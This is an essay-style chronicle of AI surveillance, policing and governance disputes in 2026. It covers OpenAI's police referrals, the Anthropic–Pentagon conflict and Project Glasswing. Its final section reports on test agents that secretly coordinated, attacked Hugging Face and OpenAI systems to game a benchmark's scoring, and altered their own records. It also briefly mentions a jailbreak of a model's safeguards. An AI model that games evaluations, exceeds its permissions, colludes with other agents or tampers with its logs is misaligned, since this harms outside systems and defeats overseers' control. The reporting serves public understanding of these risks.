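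Six months later OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account the previous June, and after employees reviewed it, the company banned the account without telling the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, cites press reports that about a dozen employees had looked at the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI had worried that frequent referrals to the police could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

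OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that in June, based on what it could see, the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", then its threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, method and time in a chat. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company did not discover that the attacker had used a second account until after the police named the attacker.

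OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but the software had found the account, so any failure lay in what people decided to do about it. A private company had made a judgment about public safety, and no Canadian official knew of it until after people had been killed.

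*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, by April 2026, the company was looking for warning signs with several kinds of software, including AI models that reason about a conversation. Trained staff then judged each flagged case in context, and users could appeal bans. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

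Two cases from 2026 show what can happen after a referral. In Florida, a man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police found he had also been harassing and threatening her directly. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. In Brazil, authorities held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt.

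The Florida case seems a clear success. The woman was in danger, and the police had her own evidence to compare with the chats. The Brazilian case is harder to judge. The defense argues that OpenAI handed over only what the user typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. A threat can look different if the user was writing fiction with the model's help, or if the model's replies had encouraged him. The company chooses what investigators see first, and they may not know what is missing.

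Governments also sent OpenAI 75 requests for the content of conversations or other user material in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in response to 62. They sent 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI volunteered more referrals about possible violence in three months than it had received requests for content in the previous six months, so the company now initiates much of this kind of policing.

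Monitoring can also reveal what governments are doing. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on secret influence campaigns. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the company inferred from those requests that Chinese police were running a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. It is good that this was exposed, but the same access would let a less scrupulous company learn the plans of officials, journalists or competitors who use its model at work.

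Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. European law requires more disclosure, and OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* for the European Union has sections on automated tools and on how users can seek redress. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks in late 2026 and had published no threshold for doing so. In one of the two cases, the company was judging an alleged threat against its own chief executive.

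### A million false alarms

Even an excellent detector will mostly flag innocent people if real threats are rare. Suppose an AI service has one billion users, of whom 1,000 (one in a million) are real threats. A detector that catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will also flag about 1,000,000 harmless people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

Human review can improve this greatly. The table shows the result if reviewers recognize 95% of the real threats and mistake 1% or 0.1% of the harmless people for threats.

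| Stage | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After review with 1% of harmless people mistaken for threats | 950 | 10,000 | 9% |
| After review with 0.1% of harmless people mistaken for threats | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |

Reviewing these million alarms at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for some 93 people, which a large company can easily afford. But its employees would read the private conversations of a million harmless people and still miss 50 of the dangerous ones.

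Reviewers therefore face a tradeoff even with better software. A company that loosens its criteria after a tragedy will catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it will also send the police to more homes where nobody planned anything. Going from the strictest row of the table to the middle one adds 9,000 harmless people. The middle row has about ten harmless people for each dangerous one, compared with a thousand for the detector alone. That is well within the hundred to one that Bostrom thought a frightened public might accept.

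All these numbers are invented, and the real ones may be better or worse. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter suggest that its reviewers dismiss nearly all alarms, but the company hasn't published the figures needed for such a table. The calculation matters most for a guard that has to act faster than people can review its decisions. If it disabled every computer it flagged, at the error rate assumed here, it would shut down a thousand harmless machines for each dangerous one. It could avoid this by looking only for exact copies of known malware, as the FBI did, but then it would miss anything new.

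### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but only by the government and those who act for it. A company may search its own service for its own reasons and give the police what it finds, so whether a guardian AI would need warrants depends partly on whom it works for.

The leading discussion of this is *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), which Gorsuch wrote for a federal appeals court shortly before he joined the Supreme Court. The internet company AOL checked images in its customers' email by computing a hash value for each, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. One of the four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman matched one that AOL employees had judged to be child pornography. AOL sent the whole email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal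 law required. An analyst there opened it without a warrant, looked at all four images and alerted the police.

Ackerman argued that the government had searched his email unlawfully. The center was a private corporation, but Gorsuch held that it was in effect part of the government. Federal law gave it duties and police powers that no other private body had, including permission to knowingly receive illegal images. The federal government also provided up to 75% of its budget.

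Gorsuch added that even if the center were private, it had acted as the government's agent. Congress knew what the center would do and allowed it, and the center intended at least partly to help the police. A private motive would not change this, since a lawyer who charges by the hour is still the client's agent. In an earlier case about drug tests for railroad workers, the Supreme Court had found that private companies could be government agents even when regulations allowed but did not require the tests, because the government had encouraged and taken part in the testing.

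The government also relied on the private-search doctrine, which lets officials repeat a search that a private party has already made, since they learn nothing new by doing so. But AOL had only matched the hash of one image and had never opened the email, so the analyst could have discovered private matters in the text or the other three attachments. Gorsuch concluded that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search and that the Fourth Amendment applied.

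Under this doctrine, if an AI company's employee reads a flagged conversation before sending it to the police, officers can argue that they are only repeating a private search. If only software has read it, they may need a warrant. In *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), Google had reported images that its software matched but no employee had opened for that report. The appeals court for the western states held that the officer needed a warrant to view them, but other appeals courts have allowed similar searches. Human review protects users from false alarms, but it can also increase what the police may see without a warrant.

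A developer that scans its own service to protect its business would probably count as private. If Congress ordered the scanning, or gave only one company's AI the power to enter other people's networks, Gorsuch's reasoning would make it hard to deny that the AI was doing the government's work. The law is less certain when officials encourage a company without requiring anything, or when a government buys AI to analyze data it already holds, which was an issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute over surveillance. A defender that wanted to avoid warrants would therefore have a reason to keep its relationship with the government informal.

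It is also unclear how much privacy users of an AI service can expect. The Supreme Court has suggested that people lose constitutional protection for records they share with banks or telephone companies. Justice Gorsuch left open whether this "third-party doctrine" covers email, and it is just as unclear whether it covers conversations with a chatbot.

Even where the Fourth Amendment applies, it is a modest obstacle. Gorsuch was confident that the police could easily get a warrant after a match like AOL's, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, made the same point. Courts may also admit evidence if officials relied in good faith on a law that seemed to permit the search. Midpage's *United States v. Ackerman* summarizes a later ruling in which precedents of that kind figure. The usual remedy, excluding evidence from a trial, would not help someone whose account a company closed or whose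 computer a guard disabled.

### Evidence that surveillance AI strengthens its owner

Legal powers would matter less if surveillance AI gave its owners little control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether it gives them control, using data on facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. This let them compare unrest and purchases across prefectures, administrative areas below the province level.

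Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both, so they also counted only the unrest that they could predict from local weather and protests elsewhere. Weather affects whether people protest on a particular day but has no obvious connection to the purchase of cameras. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

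The AI appears to have worked. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in prefectures where security agencies had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the explanation is probably not just that prefectures with more AI were richer or more modern. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer new staff afterwards, and more of the new hires worked at desks. This supports one of Forethought's fears about AI coups, that rulers will need fewer people who could refuse an order.

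The firms also gained. Within two years of their first security contract from a prefecture with high unrest, they had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Much of the new software was for commercial customers, perhaps because government data and money helped the firms develop other products. MIT News described this as a cycle in which AI quells dissent and demand for AI speeds up innovation.

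The study is good evidence that surveillance AI can strengthen a government that already wants to suppress protest and faces few limits on doing so. It is weaker evidence about democracies, because an American police department that used facial recognition to stop lawful protests would face independent courts, opposition parties and a free press, which Chinese police have little need to worry about. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main source of China's political stability. They also studied cameras in public places rather than AI that reads private messages or enters computers, which could be more powerful or less useful against crowds.

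The effect on the firms may carry over better. Beraja and colleagues point out that American military research also produced commercial technology, including the internet. A frontier developer that a democracy hired to guard its networks could gain money, experience and perhaps data that its competitors lacked. The contract would then widen the lead that had made the developer the obvious choice, even if the developer never misused its access.

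## February to July 2026: who may use the strongest models, and who decides

Anthropic was already working for the American government when they came into conflict over who would set the limits on that work. Intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened next. Judge Rita Lin wrote it in August after reviewing both sides' emails and sworn statements.

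The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. It could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

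### What each side feared

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which mistakes kill people. Its objection to surveillance had more to do with the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a contract that allows only lawful uses might not prevent them. For example, American agencies can buy many personal records in bulk without a warrant, but before AI they did not have enough people to read them all.

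In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI watch every security camera in America. He assumed 100 million cameras and a model that processes one frame from each every ten seconds. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes data, and a million tokens cost 10 cents, each camera costs about $315 a year and all of them about $30 billion. That is roughly $90 per American, less than the $140 that Bostrom thought the world could afford for his panopticon. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, so the same coverage would cost about $300 million two years later. His estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the pictures, and cameras capture much less than Bostrom's freedom tags would. But it shows why a promise to stay within the law might not reassure anyone for long.

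Amodei (2026) warned in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that its political systems might not be mature enough to use it. Lin quotes his call for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Amodei also asks governments to regulate AI "as surgically as possible", because they can coerce people who doubt the risks, and those people may turn out to be right.

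The department also had a good argument, since no army can sensibly let a contractor cut off technology its soldiers depend on. Patel, who mostly sided with Anthropic, said he would probably have refused to buy Claude on these terms if he had been running the department. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's satellite internet during a war Musk considered unjust.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since a red line would otherwise have no exceptions, but a country under drone attack may not have time to call.

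### Three days to agree

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also said the department had many other suppliers, and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

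Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government had never before applied the designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

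Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation on the grounds that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Evidence in court suggested that the company could not do this. Anthropic supplies a finished model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. After that, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down, read what the department types into it or tell whether the department is respecting the two red lines.

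Cotra fears that an AI supplier could hold power over the police and army because they cannot work without it. In early 2026, the government held most of the power. Anthropic could only refuse to sign, while the government could drive away many of Anthropic's customers within hours. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, which led to separate cases with opposite results.

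| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
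| What followed | Observers expected the government to appeal | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The procurement law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. By August the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a way into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. It argued instead that it could no longer trust a company that had grown hostile in the press. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)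 and other outlets reported that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Her ruling left the department free to choose its own suppliers.

The judges in Washington deferred much more to the department. In April they refused to pause the designation because they did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed that concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In September the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down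 unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

The two courts had partly different concerns. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it, and the answer was no. But a company also shapes a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain requests, and those refusals remain after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. The Pentagon used a different version with fewer restrictions. Still, an AI that stops working in a battle is a problem for the commander even if the supplier meant well.

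Testing before deployment should catch common refusals, but it is less likely to catch refusals that occur only in rare circumstances, and even less likely to catch a secret loyalty of the kind Forethought described. The Pentagon's general worry about models trained by someone else is therefore sound, even if it had no evidence of sabotage by Anthropic. The same worry applies equally to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

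Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the Washington ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

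The department moved to replace Anthropic before the courts had finished. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers' models. If it finished on time, the department replaced Anthropic in about seven months. That fairly short time is a rough measure of how much the department depended on the company. The switch was possible because other companies had models nearly as good. If Anthropic had held the five-year lead that a tenfold speedup in research could produce, the department might have had to accept its terms or fight with much weaker AI.

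The same competition weakened Anthropic's red lines. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a message to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". Patel points out that even if every leading company refused to help with mass surveillance, the government could use an open-weight model of similar strength about a year later. So although competition between suppliers helps prevent a company from controlling the government, it does little to protect citizens from government misuse of AI. A supplier's refusal can delay a use of AI that the law allows, and perhaps embarrass officials, but only a change in the law can stop that use.

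### Choosing whom to protect

While Anthropic was fighting the designation in court, it was also deciding what to do with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The model could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. On April 7 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to roughly 50 organizations so that they could fix their own software before attackers had anything similar. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* (Wondrasek, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase among the first partners. Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits for the model.

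Anthropic presented the limits on access as temporary. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but first it needed safeguards that would stop attackers without stopping defenders. As far as Anthropic knew, no developer had good enough safeguards.

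By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations would join them, based in more than 15 countries. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members maintained software that other organizations rely on. Anthropic described two main conditions for joining:

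- The organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which reduces the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model.
- A successful attack on its software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

These criteria make sense when access is scarce. If one company maintains a program that a thousand hospitals use, a single patch can help all of them, so giving access to 200 organizations can protect people who rely on many others. The criteria do less for a town's water company that runs its own old software. An attack on it might seriously affect 50,000 people, but that would probably not be enough to qualify the company for access.

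Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need access to the best tools. Its 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of these. If it kept admitting 150 every eight weeks, it would have fewer than 1,200 after another year, by which time it expected attackers to have models like Mythos. To help more people, it also offered an older, weaker model for scanning code and planned to let many more organizations use Mythos-level abilities for specific tasks. OpenAI later ran its own program for vetted defenders.

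Finding flaws also became easier than fixing them. Anthropic said the slowest steps were now verifying a flaw, telling the software's maintainers, and releasing a patch. Until those steps are complete, attackers could also use a list of 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's results suggest that large American firms kept up with the extra work, but many volunteer maintainers of open-source software lack a large firm's staff.

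Glasswing hardened software, mostly code that the partners maintained themselves, so it gave Anthropic little police-like power. Record-keeping was a partial exception. Wondrasek reports that Anthropic began keeping 30 days of records on how customers used Mythos-class models, when it had previously kept none for some customers. These records can help the company catch misuse, but they might also contain details of flaws that a partner has not yet fixed.

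Anthropic's power lay mostly in choosing whom to protect. If it admitted one bank and not another, the second would stay exposed for longer and might lose customers to the first. A government could also be left exposed. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first partners, although Britain's AI Security Institute already had access to the model. No European law required Anthropic to share the model, so ENISA had to persuade the company that the agency could be trusted. Anthropic admitted ENISA on June 1, after weeks of negotiations with the European Commission.

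Critics say this let Anthropic decide which infrastructure matters and who deserves to defend it. Nobody had elected the company to do this or agreed on the criteria, and an organization it turned down had no outside body to appeal to. The company also had the exclusive access that Forethought had warned about, since its own staff could use Mythos without joining any program. These problems don't require bad intentions, since even a company that chooses well can make itself indispensable to the organizations it chooses.

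The best reply is that someone had to choose who got access, and no public body was ready to. Releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers at once, and withholding it from everyone would have wasted the months before others caught up. A government agency would have needed to understand the model, vet thousands of applicants and act within weeks, and Wondrasek found no institution with clear authority to do so. This is a strong defense of what Anthropic did in April, but it weakens each time a company withholds a new model, because governments will have had more time to prepare.

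American officials also wanted the model. Anthropic briefed several agencies on it before the launch, and Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17. Around that time, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began to deploy Mythos. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which was then removing Claude from its systems as a danger to national security. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as further evidence that it did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. The government may also have been unable to act consistently, because a department can find another company to summarize its documents but cannot easily do without the model that is best at finding holes in its networks.

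### A weaker answer without notice

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from an American foreign-policy think tank, describes Fable 5's safeguards. Software checked each request for signs of risk in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's answers to train another to imitate it). If the software flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

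Users saw a notice of the switch when it involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not when it involved distillation. Someone flagged by the software for suspected copying of the model would get a weaker answer and have no way to know. Many AI researchers were dismayed and accused Anthropic of misleading users, holding back open-source research and concentrating power in private companies. Anthropic apologized, and on June 11 it made these switches visible too.

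Secrecy is useful here because a copier who sees a warning can change the wording until the warning stops. Without a warning, the copier may train a new model on thousands of poor answers. Distillation could also spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards, but it threatens Anthropic's income too. The company was therefore protecting its commercial interests with the same tools it used for public safety, and it hid them only when using them against distillation.

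That secrecy put honest users at a disadvantage. A researcher comparing Fable with other models might have unknowingly recorded Opus 4.8's results as Fable's. Users who didn't know about the switch had no reason to rephrase the question, complain, or use another company's model, as they could have after a visible refusal. The episode was brief and probably did little harm, but it matters because a company that answers questions for a large part of the public could quietly give some people worse advice than others, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

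### The government takes the decision

The Trump administration had favored light regulation of AI until Mythos. On June 2, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing, Trump signed an executive order to create an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the Stimson Center, the clearinghouse would coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

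Screening gives someone outside the company a chance to find dangers before the public does. But if attackers will have a comparable model in six months, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of defenders' head start, unless they can use the model while officials examine it. During the review, the government is also one of the few with access to the model. Officials who also want to use it for spying are a weaker check than reviewers who only want to know whether it is safe.

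In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) urged the government to go further. He compared frontier models to airplanes and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their models for testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse a release that threatened public safety. Amodei thought disclosure rules had been enough while the risks were uncertain, but Mythos convinced him that those rules were no longer enough.

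Patel had warned in March that such powers could become a "fully loaded bazooka" in the hands of a future leader who wanted to abuse them. He thought terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" were vague enough to cover almost anything. A government could call a model a threat because it refused to help with surveillance, or deceptive because it criticized the government's tariffs. Patel found it ironic that Anthropic was asking for more regulation.

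After Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable, a way around its safeguards, the government imposed export controls on both of Anthropic's new models on June 12. Wondrasek describes the alleged jailbreak as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Defenders make this kind of request every day, but someone who reads the fix can learn how to attack computers that don't have it yet. Blocking all such requests would make the model nearly useless for hardening software.

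The controls barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version of Mythos then available to Glasswing partners. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the ban also covered foreigners living there, including some Anthropic employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

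All the Glasswing partners, including American power and water companies, thus lost a defensive tool because of an order about foreigners. ENISA had been a partner for 11 days. Wondrasek calls the order the first use of export controls on an AI model that a company was already selling, and reports that French politicians from the far right to the far left took it as proof that Europe could not depend on foreign suppliers. Glasswing's foreign partners, who had needed to trust only Anthropic when they joined, now knew that the American government could also withdraw their protection without having to show that they had done anything wrong.

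Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, could find flaws about as well. The Stimson Center notes that the order followed a public quarrel over military use of Claude, which raised suspicion that the government was using safety rules to discipline Anthropic for disobedience. The timing alone does not prove this, since officials who had just learned of a way around the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool had a plausible reason to act quickly. But by June 18, when Wondrasek was writing, the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, which a government with good reasons can usually do.

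To regain access, customers had to go through the same officials. In mid-June, according to Wondrasek, they needed individual licenses from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, which had published neither criteria nor a timetable. Despite their breach, Anthropic and the government were discussing joint work on Mythos in several sensitive areas by late August, according to Lin.

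The June controls are a poor example of the regulator Amodei has in mind. An aviation authority grounds airplanes under standards that manufacturers know in advance, and it normally grounds every airplane with the same fault. On June 12 the government instead stopped one company's models with a tool designed mainly for goods and technical secrets. Amodei could fairly say that this is what happens without a proper regulator. Patel could reply that the officials who improvised the ban would also have run the regulator. Published standards and a right of appeal would limit them, but the Washington ruling on the Pentagon's designation suggests that some judges would defer heavily to any claim of national security.

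### A short head start or stronger defenses for everyone

The Stimson Center's article, published on June 29, criticizes both Anthropic and the government for putting too much effort into keeping powerful models away from bad actors and too little into making computer systems hard to attack. According to the article, open-weight models are so close behind that anyone will probably be able to download something like Mythos within a year, and foreign companies outside American control will catch up too. Restrictions would then no longer protect anyone, but the companies and agencies that had grown used to deciding who may use AI might keep that power.

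The article recommends spending on faster patching and on software that detects an intruder's behavior even when the flaw is unknown. It also recommends that the United States keep supporting open models, which researchers can inspect and poorer countries can adapt to their own needs. Otherwise, countries that fear another sudden ban might turn to Chinese models.

Much of this agrees with Anthropic's own case for Glasswing. The Stimson Center and Anthropic both expect the lead to last a year or less, and both think defenders should use that time to fix their software. The Stimson Center also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It objects to making such restrictions the normal way to handle every powerful model, because less scrupulous companies could copy the practice and use safety as an excuse to control who gets access and what answers they receive.

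The main weakness in the case for resilience, as in Toner's case for adaptation, is that defenders need time. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers could have begun using it before the partners found those 10,000 flaws. Restriction gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if people use it to install patches. Organizations outside the program need to know which patches matter and have staff to install them.

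The June 2 order directed agencies to prioritize cybersecurity and give more people access to AI tools for defense, but the Stimson Center found these parts vague. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American utilities and hospitals defend themselves, would be a natural public body to decide who should get a model like Mythos first, but the administration had proposed cutting its budget by $700 million for 2027.

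## August to December 2026: the defenders' own failures and wider powers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which a developer needs to know before deciding who should get them. The test used AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, hundreds of these agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and other AI software, though nobody had told them to.

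### An attack nobody ordered

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The most detailed outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third worked for the safety group Redwood Research. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had previously asked whether an AI company could overpower nations.

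OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They did this even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

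The attack was also unnecessary. The agents could already produce the required data, but they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, adds that the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything the agents could do, and that the agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main driver of the incident was a prototype that the company had built for internal research and did not intend to release. Defense One (2026) reported that Cotra wrote that the incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving.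 In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

The threat here came from OpenAI, one of the companies the public was relying on for defense. Gated release could not have prevented it, because gated release controls which outsiders may use a model, and these agents were running inside the company. A rule that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered them either.

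The incident also weakens the common idea of controlling a guardian AI by having several AI systems watch one another. Bengio's plan for a network of labs relies on good AIs to resist a bad one. In July, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Using several different models did not prevent this. Bengio's AIs would come from separate labs and, unlike these agents, would have the job of opposing a rogue AI. Still, a supervisor should not assume that a large number of agents will give independent opinions.

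Supervisors would also want a record of what the guard did. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own records and had succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A guard's records are therefore much more useful as evidence if the guard cannot change them. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so any access was clearly wrong. But if a guard had standing permission to enter other people's computers, its owner would first have to work out which of the thousands of times it entered were wrong.

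METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits considering how its wording might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

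OpenAI paused some of its work on its most capable models. By November it was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). With this monitoring, OpenAI polices its own agents on its own machines, which requires no power over anyone else. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expected that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

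### More than 100 companies ask for a surge

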